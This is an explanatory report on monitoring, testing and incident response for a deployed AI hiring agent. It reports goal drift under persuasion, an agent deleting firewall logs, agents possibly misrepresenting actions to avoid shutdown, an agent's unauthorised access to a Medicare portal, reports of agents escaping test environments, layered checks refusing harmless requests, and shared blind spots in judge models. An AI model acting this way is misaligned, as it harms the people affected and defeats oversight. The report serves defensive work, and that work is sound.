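Here eᵢ is the share of calls of type i in the baseline, aᵢ is the share now, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all types.

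| Tool call | Baseline share (eᵢ) | Share now (aᵢ) | aᵢ − eᵢ | ln(aᵢ/eᵢ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Write | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Email | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.693 | 0.069 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.085 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean the model needs rebuilding. The hiring agent's index of 0.085 would not set off an alarm, even though its emails have doubled from 100 to 200 per 1,000 calls. The formula gives emails no extra weight even though they can't be unsent, so the company should set a separate limit on them.

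Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the customary limits to a 1994 book by Lewis and criticise them for ignoring the size of the sample. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of observations roughly follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for chance differences. With three types of call, the result exceeds 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. For 50 calls it is 50 × 0.085, or about 4.2, which could well be chance. For 1,000 calls it is 85, which could not. (Calls within one run depend on each other, so a cautious tester would require a larger result.)

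*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the proper limit falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of categories. In a simulation by Potgieter and colleagues, samples of 50 observations in ten equal categories exceeded the 0.25 limit 24 per cent of the time, although nothing had changed.

A test that checks only whether a change could be due to chance has the opposite fault, because with enough data it flags changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues propose that a company first decide how large a shift it will tolerate in any category, then test whether the real shift is larger. If the hiring company tolerated five percentage points, the ten-point rise in emails would raise an alarm once there were enough calls to rule out chance.

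The index also compares only each call type's share of the total. If the agent got stuck in a loop and made twice as many calls of every type, the index would be zero, so the company also needs the number of calls per run.

### Measuring success without an answer key

A change in tool calls may be harmless, so the company also wants to know whether the agent still does its job well. This is hard to measure because nobody has a list of correct rankings. It may take a year to judge how a new employee performs, and nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

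Recruiters' corrections are a convenient substitute, but a fall in their number may only mean that recruiters have stopped reading. It is safer to have recruiters grade a random sample of real runs without first seeing the agent's ranking. A language model can grade more runs, but its supplier may update it too. The company can check for this by having the model regrade the same set of past runs every month, because a change in those grades means the grader has changed.

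Small declines take a long time to detect. Suppose the company wants to notice a fall in success from 90 to 85 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, which gives the figure 1.96 below, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall, which gives 0.84. The number of runs it needs in each sample, before and after the change, is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

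If recruiters grade 50 runs a week, grading 680 takes more than three months. Detecting a fall from 90 to 75 per cent takes only about 100 runs in each sample, or two weeks of grading. Weekly grading therefore works reasonably well for finding serious failures but poorly for finding slight ones. The nightly tests produce 680 runs in four nights, but they reuse the same 40 applications, so they provide less information than runs on 680 different ones.

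A running total, a method from factory quality control, can detect a small decline sooner. The company adds 7 points for every failed run and subtracts 1 for every success, never letting the total fall below zero. If 10 per cent of runs fail, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays low. If 15 per cent fail, it rises by an average of 0.2 points per run. With an alarm at 60 points, the company would detect the decline after about 230 graded runs on average and get a false alarm about once every 3,600 runs.

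The running total is faster partly because it does not wait for a complete sample. It also relies on a known failure rate of 10 per cent, which the company must have measured carefully beforehand. Lowering the alarm threshold to 40 points would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

### Losing the goal during a long run

Nightly tests of single applications cannot show whether an agent gradually departs from its instructions during a long run. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this goal drift is hard to detect as it happens because each step looks plausible. A check at the end of the run may find the drift only after the agent has done a lot of work.

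Most of the evidence comes from real models in artificial settings. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage an investment fund in a simulated stock market. In one version, they told the models to maximise profit while showing them emails and news articles with arguments for lower carbon emissions. In another, they swapped the goals. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without such pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent would give a drift score of 0.2.

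When the goal was simply stated, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for lower emissions. Reminding the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift in every model. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four agents drifted to some degree.

Newer models resist this pressure much better, but they can pick up drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated market. GPT-4o-mini, one of the original four models, drifted again, while the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and others recognised the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across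 the tests.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently pursued the old goal. The hiring company should therefore start new runs when it changes its agent's model or prompt, rather than let the new version continue from the old history. Each experiment had only ten simulated runs. A similar test in a simulated emergency room had five and gave different results for inherited drift. The experiments show that inherited drift can happen, but not how often it does at work.

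*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary work. Each coding agent had 12 tasks to do in a row and a rule to follow throughout. In one case, the rule was to save time by reusing a login check instead of repeating it. Supposed colleagues and auditors argued in code comments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

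Many security engineers would prefer what GPT-5 mini did. But a company that checked only the first task would have concluded that the agent followed its rules. An attacker could also write the same kind of comment. In a different test, Grok Code Fast 1 became less cautious and stopped anonymising user records after comments argued that the full data were more useful. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that their codebases were small and their rules somewhat contrived.

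*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming figures, with task success falling from 87.3 to 50.6 per cent in systems that drift. These are projections from a simulation of 847 workflows, with no deployed agents. They depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence of how real agents behave.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This would catch an agent that had replaced its goal, but not the agents in Menon and colleagues' tests that recognised the right goal and failed to pursue it. The agencies also recommend checking whether an agent does what it says it will do. For a ranking of 200 applicants, the company could compare how many database searches the agent ran for the first 50 and for the last 50. It could also avoid most of the problem by scoring each applicant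 in a separate run.

### Setting alarms and choosing a baseline

False alarms add up across measures, as they do across tool calls. If the company checks 20 measures a day and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect one a day. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it would get one about every seven weeks, but would miss more small changes. It makes sense to set strict limits where errors could do serious harm. One attempt to email an address outside the recruitment database should raise an alarm at once, whereas a change in the average length of summaries can wait for a weekly review.

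Combining the measures into one score reduces the number of alarms but can hide a serious problem. Rath proposes an index of 12 measures, including tool use, output length and how often people have to intervene, that triggers an alarm when it stays below 0.75. Human intervention has a weight of about 0.07, so if recruiters started correcting every run and the other 11 measures stayed perfect, the index would fall only to about 0.93.

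An alarm shows that something has changed, possibly for the better. For example, if a new model can read scanned certificates, the agent will ask fewer applicants for documents, and the mix of tool calls will move away from the baseline. Someone should then examine a sample of runs and, if the change is good, approve a new baseline with a date and a reason.

Updating the baseline automatically is convenient but can hide a slow decline. If the software always compares this month with last month, and the agent's success rate falls by one percentage point a month, no single comparison will look serious, but after ten months the rate will have fallen ten points. The company should keep the originally approved baseline and compare against that as well.

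The season can also distort a baseline. If the company measured the agent in October, when graduates apply, January's applications will look like drift. Once the agent has run for a year, the company can compare January with the previous January. Before then, it can introduce a new version gradually, as IMDA recommends, and run the old and new versions on the same applications for a few weeks. Any difference beyond normal variation between runs must then come from the new version.

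Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline, which is too few for a stable estimate. If 18 of 20 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent. A bad baseline is worse than an unstable one, because drift monitoring will treat a fault present from the start as normal, and Rath does not require the first 20 interactions to be good. If the hiring agent undervalued career breaks when the committee approved it, it could continue to do so for years without triggering an alarm. The company therefore has to check the first baseline against recruiters' independent judgements and the fairness measures described earlier, and repeat those checks even when nothing appears to have changed.

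## What must the tools do when an agent has misbehaved?

Suppose the database vendor updates its server one Monday night, and the new version sometimes merges the records of two applicants with similar names. Before morning, the hiring agent emails 31 people to ask for missing documents. Its email template has one blank, for the name of the document, and in seven emails the agent fills the blank with a sentence from someone else's interview notes. The policy engine allows these emails because the rest of each one matches the template. At 8.40 on Tuesday, an applicant phones to ask why the company wants proof of recovery from a back operation they never had.

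The company's response has ten steps, and most of them depend on information from the tools it already runs.

| Step | Where the information comes from | What the company loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Traces, compared with the baseline | It cannot tell a fault from a misunderstanding |
| Stop the run | The harness and policy engine | It may have to shut down the database or email for everyone |
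| Revoke credentials | The identity system | If agents share an account, it locks out all of them |
| Find other agents with the same component | Component lists in the registry | It has to ask every team |
| Preserve evidence | Traces, policy decisions, a copy of the agent's memory | Nobody can establish the cause |
| Undo what it can | The database's change log, with the agent's identity on each change | It has to restore a full backup and lose people's later work |
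| Tell those affected | Traces, matched with contact details | It has to warn everyone or guess |
| Fix | Traces, and the registry's record of approved versions | It may repair the wrong part |
| Retest | Red-team and bias tests | It learns from the next applicant whether the fix worked |
| Resume | Approval in the registry, new credentials | Nobody can say who decided to restart the agent, or on what evidence |

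Shutting down the harness may erase any data held only in working memory, so an engineer should pause the agent and copy that memory before ending the run.

Much of the work has to happen before an incident. Saul (2026), who runs the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends listing every account, key and token an AI system uses, mapping where its data goes, and preparing a decision tree for containment. The tree should cover what the company can isolate without breaking other work, and the likely consequences of doing nothing. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer, writes in the opinion piece *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their incident plans for AI, but gives no figures.

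### Why stopping is harder than it sounds

Telling the agent to stop is the weakest method, because the model might misread the instruction or ignore it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. The harness should therefore block any further steps, and the identity system should cancel the agent's tokens so that the database rejects its calls even if the harness has a fault.

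Neither measure can recall an email that has been sent. The company could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that staff have time to cancel them, but this helps mainly when an agent sends many messages at once. The hiring agent sent about one request every 20 minutes overnight, so at 8.40 the delay would have let staff cancel one email at most.

An agent may also have started other agents that keep running after it stops. If the hiring agent had launched sub-agents to verify degrees, each with its own token, they could continue writing to universities. The identity system can cancel all their tokens together only if it recorded which agent requested each one. Scheduled jobs can also restart a stopped agent. The interview-scheduling agent may already have read a faulty ranking from the hiring agent, so the company has to trace the hiring agent's outputs as well as its sub-agents.

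The tools must also deal with work that the agent left half done. Suppose the email service accepts a message, but the agent stops before the recruitment database records it. After a restart, the agent finds no record and sends the message again. To prevent this, the harness can give each action a unique number and log it before acting, and the email service can ignore a number it has already received. The agent may also have rescored only 90 of the 140 applicants for a vacancy, leaving a ranking that mixes good and bad scores. The software should mark that ranking as incomplete so that no recruiter uses it.

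Stopping the hiring agent completely does little harm because applications can wait. If a payroll agent misbehaves on the last day of the month, it may be better to take away one of its tools and have a person do that part of the work.

The company next searches its registry for the vendor's server and finds a dozen other agents that use it. It can block the server's new version for all of them while their owners check for damage. The server's connection log may also list agents that nobody registered, such as the recruiter's weekend copy.

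### Undoing the agent's changes

Restoring Monday's backup would remove the bad rankings, but also everything recruiters had entered since. Reversing only the agent's changes is better, and the company can do this if the database stores the earlier value, the agent's identity and the run number with each change. If a recruiter has since edited a ranking, a person has to decide which parts to keep.

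People may also have acted on the bad data. If a recruiter approved two rejections at 8.15 after reading a faulty ranking, restoring the ranking does not reverse those decisions. Someone has to reconsider both applicants and write to them.

The agent should not clean up after itself, since it might repeat the error or overwrite the evidence. Engineers should copy the affected records before anyone repairs them.

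### Records that show tampering

Evidence is worth little if someone could have changed it. A hash chain makes changes detectable. "Hash" is another word for the digest described earlier. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the function that computes the hash, and hᵢ is the hash of entry i. The table uses invented four-character hashes, though real ones are much longer.

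| Entry | Contents | Hash of the entry before | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Agent read applicant A's notes | 7c1e | 90ab |
| 412 | Agent emailed applicant B | 90ab | d35f |
| 413 | Recruiter approved a rejection | d35f | 2e88 |

If someone changes "applicant B" to "applicant C" in entry 412, its hash no longer matches the d35f recorded in entry 413. But an intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the company should copy the latest hash to a separate system, say every hour. The intruder could then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy without being detected. The copies also expose an intruder who cuts off the end of the log, because the remaining log would lack a copied hash.

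A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent wrote its own log, it could record the wrong recipient or leave out an email, and the chain would still be valid. The harness, policy engine and database should therefore write the entries, and the agent's credential should not let it add, change or delete any. The patching agent described earlier deleted firewall logs because its permissions allowed it to. Comparing the log with the email service's record of sent messages can also reveal missing entries.

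In a self-check for companies, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their records, or only say that they found no evidence of tampering. Finding no evidence may just mean that the records are poor.

### What OpenAI's incidents teach about detection and notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. It had been asked to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact relatively minor because the data were aggregated statistics rather than individuals' records,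 according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He called the delay in reporting the breach "utterly unacceptable".

The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, up to 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days later.

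OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" (quoted in Information Age). It could do so only because it had kept the records, and it would probably have found nothing if it had deleted them after 30 days. But searching old traces is a poor substitute for an alert when the breach happens. With billions of runs, even a detector that flagged one in a million would produce thousands of cases to examine.

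The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before sending a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An early notice can be short, covering what happened, when, which systems it involved, what remains unknown and whom to call. The affected organisation can then protect itself and preserve its own logs while the investigation continues.

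OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the problem on 15 September. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Bot Mutiny reports that the agency did not ask the company for details until 22 September. Both organisations needed a named contact and a rule that someone must acknowledge the message. OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company named four agencies whose systems its models had reached.

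The Medicare breach was one of a series of incidents. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour, with six reports from the previous six months. A month later it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

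These disclosures are useful, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from cases that a company finds and selects itself. They are also probably incomplete. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading developers think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped test environments over the summer.

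### The ten practices of October 2026

After that summer, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which has ten voluntary practices in five stages. The right-hand column applies them to the hiring agent.

| Stage | Practices | For the hiring company |
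|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Limit the agent's access, and rehearse stopping it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Plant a known fault and see whether an alarm follows |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Copy traces and memory, stop the agent, cancel its tokens |
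| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Retest, then restart with tighter rules |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Write to applicants, and check which authorities to tell |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. They call such agents "SI agents", for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy them. The hiring agent is much more limited, so the company can skip some of the advice, such as watching for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model).

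The agencies' other advice suits any deployer. They recommend planning responses to defined scenarios, automating those responses where possible, scoring incidents by severity, and running drills. They also recommend recording near-misses, which are events that create a foreseeable risk of an incident but don't become one. An eighth email containing someone's notes would probably count as a near-miss if a recruiter caught it before it was sent.

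Their definition of a "control incident" is narrower than a deployer needs. It covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that breach the operator's rules or controls. It excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker gave the instruction. If hidden text in a CV had caused the seven emails, the applicants would have suffered the same harm, so the company should use one response process for both kinds of incident.

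Johnson also reports that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers do almost exactly that in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to read.

### Does the guidance help the people affected?

In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This criticism seems partly fair. Three of the ten practices concern reporting, and the agencies advise developers to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. But the advice is voluntary and is written for the organisation whose agent did the damage. The practices give an organisation in Services Australia's position no instructions of its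 own and no power to demand the traces.

Some industry material fills part of the gap. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has a section on the separate responsibilities of AI providers and their customers, though the victim of an incident may be neither. SANS asks whether a company's incident plan covers a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers.

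In the hiring example, the applicants are the outsiders. The company should write the same day to the people whose notes leaked, say what the email contained and who received it, and ask the recipients to delete it. The other 24 people who received requests need to know whether they must still send anything. The company also needs a phone number or address that a person monitors, because the agent reads replies to its own emails. If an applicant had replied instead of phoning, the complaint would have gone to the agent that caused the problem.

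### Fixing, retesting and resuming

The company goes back to version 2.4 of the server, which removes the known cause. It also replaces the blank in the template with a fixed list of document names, so this template cannot leak interview notes even if another fault mixes up records.

The tester then adds pairs of applicants with similar names to the permanent tests. Seven of the 31 emails (23 per cent) went wrong. If the fault still occurred at that rate, the chance of 20 clean test runs would be 0.77 to the power of 20, or about 0.5 per cent. Twenty clean runs are good evidence that the fault is fixed, but only if the test applicants resemble the ones who triggered it. The company should also repeat its bias analysis, because some ethnic groups share a small number of surnames and merged records may have harmed people in those groups more often.

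According to Johnson, the agencies want senior leaders to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. For the hiring agent, the risk committee can do this by approving the repaired version in the registry. The identity system then issues new credentials, and recruiters approve every email, including requests for documents, for the first week.

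## How do the tools work together?

The hiring company could recover from the email incident only because its tools shared information. A company with all five kinds of software can still repeat a known mistake if information about it never reaches the tool that could prevent it.

### What each tool sends to the others

| From | To | What it sends | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Identity system and policy engine | Approved tools, permissions and state | A retired agent keeps a working credential |
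| Registry | Red-team and bias testers | Current version, tools and risk tier | Testers examine an old version, or miss a high-risk agent |
| Red-teaming | Guardrails | A successful attack, which becomes a rule | The same attack works on the live agent |
| Red-teaming | Release tests | The same attack, which becomes a permanent test | A later update brings the weakness back |
| Bias analysis | Registry | Results for each version, with any conditions | The risk committee approves a version without knowing whom it disadvantages |
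| Bias analysis | Drift monitoring | Selection rates at approval, as a baseline | A gap between groups grows slowly and sets off no alarm |
| Guardrails | Red-teaming | Real attacks that the guardrails blocked | Testers keep using last year's attacks |
| Guardrails | Drift monitoring | Counts of blocked and held actions | Nobody notices that the agent has begun to attempt forbidden emails |
| Drift monitoring | Registry | An alarm with sample traces, which reopens the approval | The entry still reads "approved" although the agent behaves differently |

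These links work only if every record carries the same agent identifier and version number. If the same agent is "the recruitment bot" in the red-team report and HR-014 in the traces, somebody has to match the records by hand.

Turning a finding into a rule also takes judgement. If a hidden sentence in a CV makes the agent email interview notes to an outside address, a rule that blocks that sentence is much weaker than the earlier rule that every address must come from the recruitment database. The tester should still keep the original attack as a permanent test, because someone may later change or remove the rule.

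A drift alarm should reopen the agent's approval but not always stop the agent. If every alarm stopped it, recruiters would soon ask to have the alarms switched off. Instead, the registry could mark the agent "under review". The policy engine could then hold every email for a recruiter to check, until the agent's owner has read some recent traces.

### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the supplier announces that it will retire the hiring agent's model. On Microsoft's cloud service, for example, a model is normally available for 18 months after its general release, and customers can look up its retirement date from the start. Microsoft names a replacement 90 to 120 days before that date, emails customers at least 60 days before it, and grants no extensions.

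Customers on standard plans can let Microsoft upgrade their model when a new default appears, let it do so when the current model is retired, or refuse automatic upgrades, in which case the agent stops working on the retirement date. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends manual upgrades for high-risk applications. Manual upgrades suit the hiring agent because a stopped agent only delays applications, whereas an untested model might reject people unfairly.

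An automatic upgrade may also install a model that the customer could not have tried on the same service. When Microsoft retired two versions of gpt-4o in March 2026, it moved customers of its regional service to gpt-5.1, which that service had not offered before.

The hiring company first searches its registry for the retiring model and finds nine agents that use it. It also has to find other software that uses the model. *AI Assurance* (2026) points out that one request may pass through several model calls, such as a safety check and a step that rewrites the query, and that each needs new tests. The company's judge, which reviews letters, and its grader, which scores test runs, both use the retiring model.

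The company should not replace the agent's model and the grader's model on the same day, because nobody could then tell which replacement had changed the scores. While the old model still works, the old grader can score both versions of the agent. The new grader can then rescore the same runs, which shows how its scores differ from the old grader's.

#### Testing the new version

Average scores are a poor guide to whether the new model can replace the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher on average than GPT-5.4 but did reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of the questions. All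 nine comparisons included questions on which results improved and questions on which they got worse. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were inconsistent, so results on an easier task would probably change less.

Some of the losses were small departures from a required format. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but only 0.04 points under marking that tolerated formatting differences. A recruiter might not notice a formatting difference in an acknowledgement email, but the policy engine would block the email because it no longer matched the template.

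The company's nightly test runs each of 40 applications five times. That is enough to track the average but not to judge a single application, because its successes would have to fall from five to one or zero for the change to be statistically significant. For a new model, the tester should run the most important applications about 50 times each.

The tester then replays a month of harmless applications to see whether the new model sets off more false alarms, because a classifier tuned on the old model's writing may flag the new model's tool calls more often. The tester has to make any change to a guardrail's threshold before running the attack tests, because the results apply only to the settings used in the tests.

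Rerunning the saved attacks is necessary but does not show that the new model is safe. The prompt injection tests in *INFUSE* (2026) compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 per cent of runs, compared with 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. This fits CAISI's finding that more capable models are not consistently safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that only 1.4 to 7.9 per cent of the attacks that drew harmful content from one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another. The hidden attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition carried over between models much more often, so the Gemma figures may not apply to agents. Even so, the tester needs to develop some attacks against the new model.

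The bias tests also have to be rerun when the model is replaced. The reversal that Gao and colleagues found between older and newer models also occurred among OpenAI's models. After GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. A clean result for the old model is therefore weak evidence about its replacement, even when both come from the same supplier.

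Suppose the hiring agent's new version fails only the bias tests. In 400 pairs of applications that differ only in the name, it asks only the group B applicant for an extra certificate in 38 pairs, and only the group A applicant in 12. McNemar's test gives (|38 − 12| − 1)² ÷ 50 = 12.5, far above the limit of 3.84. The company changes the prompt so that the vacancy's requirements determine which certificates the agent may request. Because this creates another version, the tester repeats all the tests.

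#### Limited release and the decision

The repaired version starts with three vacancies, and recruiters approve every email. The company should divide the work by vacancy rather than send a random tenth of applicants to the new version, because everyone competing for the same job should deal with the same version.

Meanwhile, the old version processes the same applications without saving or sending anything. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions produce different outcomes. Suppose this happens for 26 of 200 applications, or 13 per cent. If running the old version twice also produces different outcomes for 16 applications, perhaps ten of the 26 changes come from the new model, but recruiters should read all 26. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a ruder rejection letter, so recruiters also need to read some letters where the outcome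 stayed the same.

The company must also check that the new model is the one answering. For an experiment in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) requested one of Anthropic's models, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each response.

If the results stay within the agreed limits, the risk committee approves the new version and its baseline. If they don't, the company returns to the old version, but it can do this only until the supplier switches the old model off. After that, the company needs another approved model or recruiters who can do the work by hand, so it should aim to finish this process a few weeks before the retirement date.

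### What may block a release

The hiring company's rule is that failing any blocking test stops the release, however good the other results are. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a similar system. The deployer writes down how the model must behave, groups the tests by type of risk, and blocks an update if any group misses its threshold. For the hiring agent, the thresholds might be:

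| Result in the tests | Effect on the release |
|---|---|
| The agent sends an unapproved invitation or rejection, or emails one person's data to another | One confirmed case blocks it, and nobody can waive this |
| A serious attack succeeds | Blocked until a fix also stops new variants of the attack |
| A statistically significant gap between groups exceeds the committee's limit | Blocked until the company has found the cause and reduced the gap |
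| Success in any category of task falls below 95 per cent | Blocked unless the risk committee accepts the loss in writing |
| Runs cost more or take longer | The owner decides |

The committee must set these limits before anyone sees the results, or people who want the release will be tempted to move them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking for broken requirements rather than changes in wording, which are normal with a language model.

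Thresholds also produce mistakes by chance. Suppose a version must succeed in at least 95 per cent of 200 independent test runs. A version with a true success rate of 96 per cent will fail about 18 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 93 per cent will pass about one time in six. If developers can test the weaker version up to three times, its chance of passing rises to about 42 per cent. They should therefore retest a failed version only after making a real change to it, or with a larger test agreed in advance.

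Chishti and colleagues say that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they leave the right method as an open problem. Their trial was small, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each, but in it a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, possibly because of an unannounced change by the supplier.

### Do more layers make an agent safer?

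Guidance on AI security usually recommends several layers of checks, so that one catches what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that nobody who recommends layers says how much each one helps.

Suppose one check misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and another misses 20 per cent. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 per cent. If the weaker check misses everything that the stronger one misses, together they miss 10 per cent, and the weaker check adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

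joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. In this example the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6 per cent, so 56 of every 1,000 harmful actions get through, compared with 20 if the misses were uncorrelated.

Yang measured this by testing a set of fixed rules and several language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that a good check would block.

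| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Rules combined with a judge model performed almost exactly as expected if their errors were independent. Two judge models together let through nearly five times as many harmful actions as expected under the same assumption. Using judges from different companies did no better in the cases where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

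Checks that use the same model have the same training and so probably the same blind spots. Wording that persuades the hiring agent that a recruiter has approved a rejection may also persuade a judge that uses the same model. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between ordinary language models and models designed for grading.

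Some cases are also hard for every judge. In Yang's data, difficulty explained between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' extra shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it. Whatever the cause, agreement between two judges is weak evidence that an action is safe. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that agreement looks the same whether both models are right or both have made the same mistake.

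Yang's results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and the test cases came from the project that built the rules. The rules missed 52.9 per cent of a set of cloud computing cases that they did not cover. On dangerous commands that another team collected, the rules' misses overlapped with the judges' misses more than in the main test, but less than the judges' misses overlapped with one another.

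Improving one check may not improve the whole set. Yang added rules for cloud systems that cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges together already caught the extra cases. One judge missed 1.4 per cent of harmful actions if referring an action to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8 per cent if it didn't. At the hiring company, a referral catches a harmful action only if a recruiter reads it properly.

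Extra layers also stop more harmless work. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards on an older open model. Based on separate tests of each safeguard, the set should have refused 60 per cent of harmless test requests, but it refused 83 per cent. More attacks also got through than expected. The hiring company should therefore run its saved attacks and a month of ordinary applications through all its checks together. If it can run only two checks on emails, it should choose a fixed rule about recipients and a judge of the wording, rather than two judges.

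### One supplier's platform or separate tools?

Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, is an example of the single-supplier approach. In November 2026 Microsoft grouped its guardrails, evaluators, AI Red Teaming Agent and a new compliance view under the name Foundry Safety. An administrator can set policies covering approved models, tools, outgoing connections and required guardrails, and find every agent that breaks one. A developer can look up an agent to see which policies it breaks and why. If someone switched the hiring agent to an unapproved model, the company would not need to write its own software to connect the violation to the policy.

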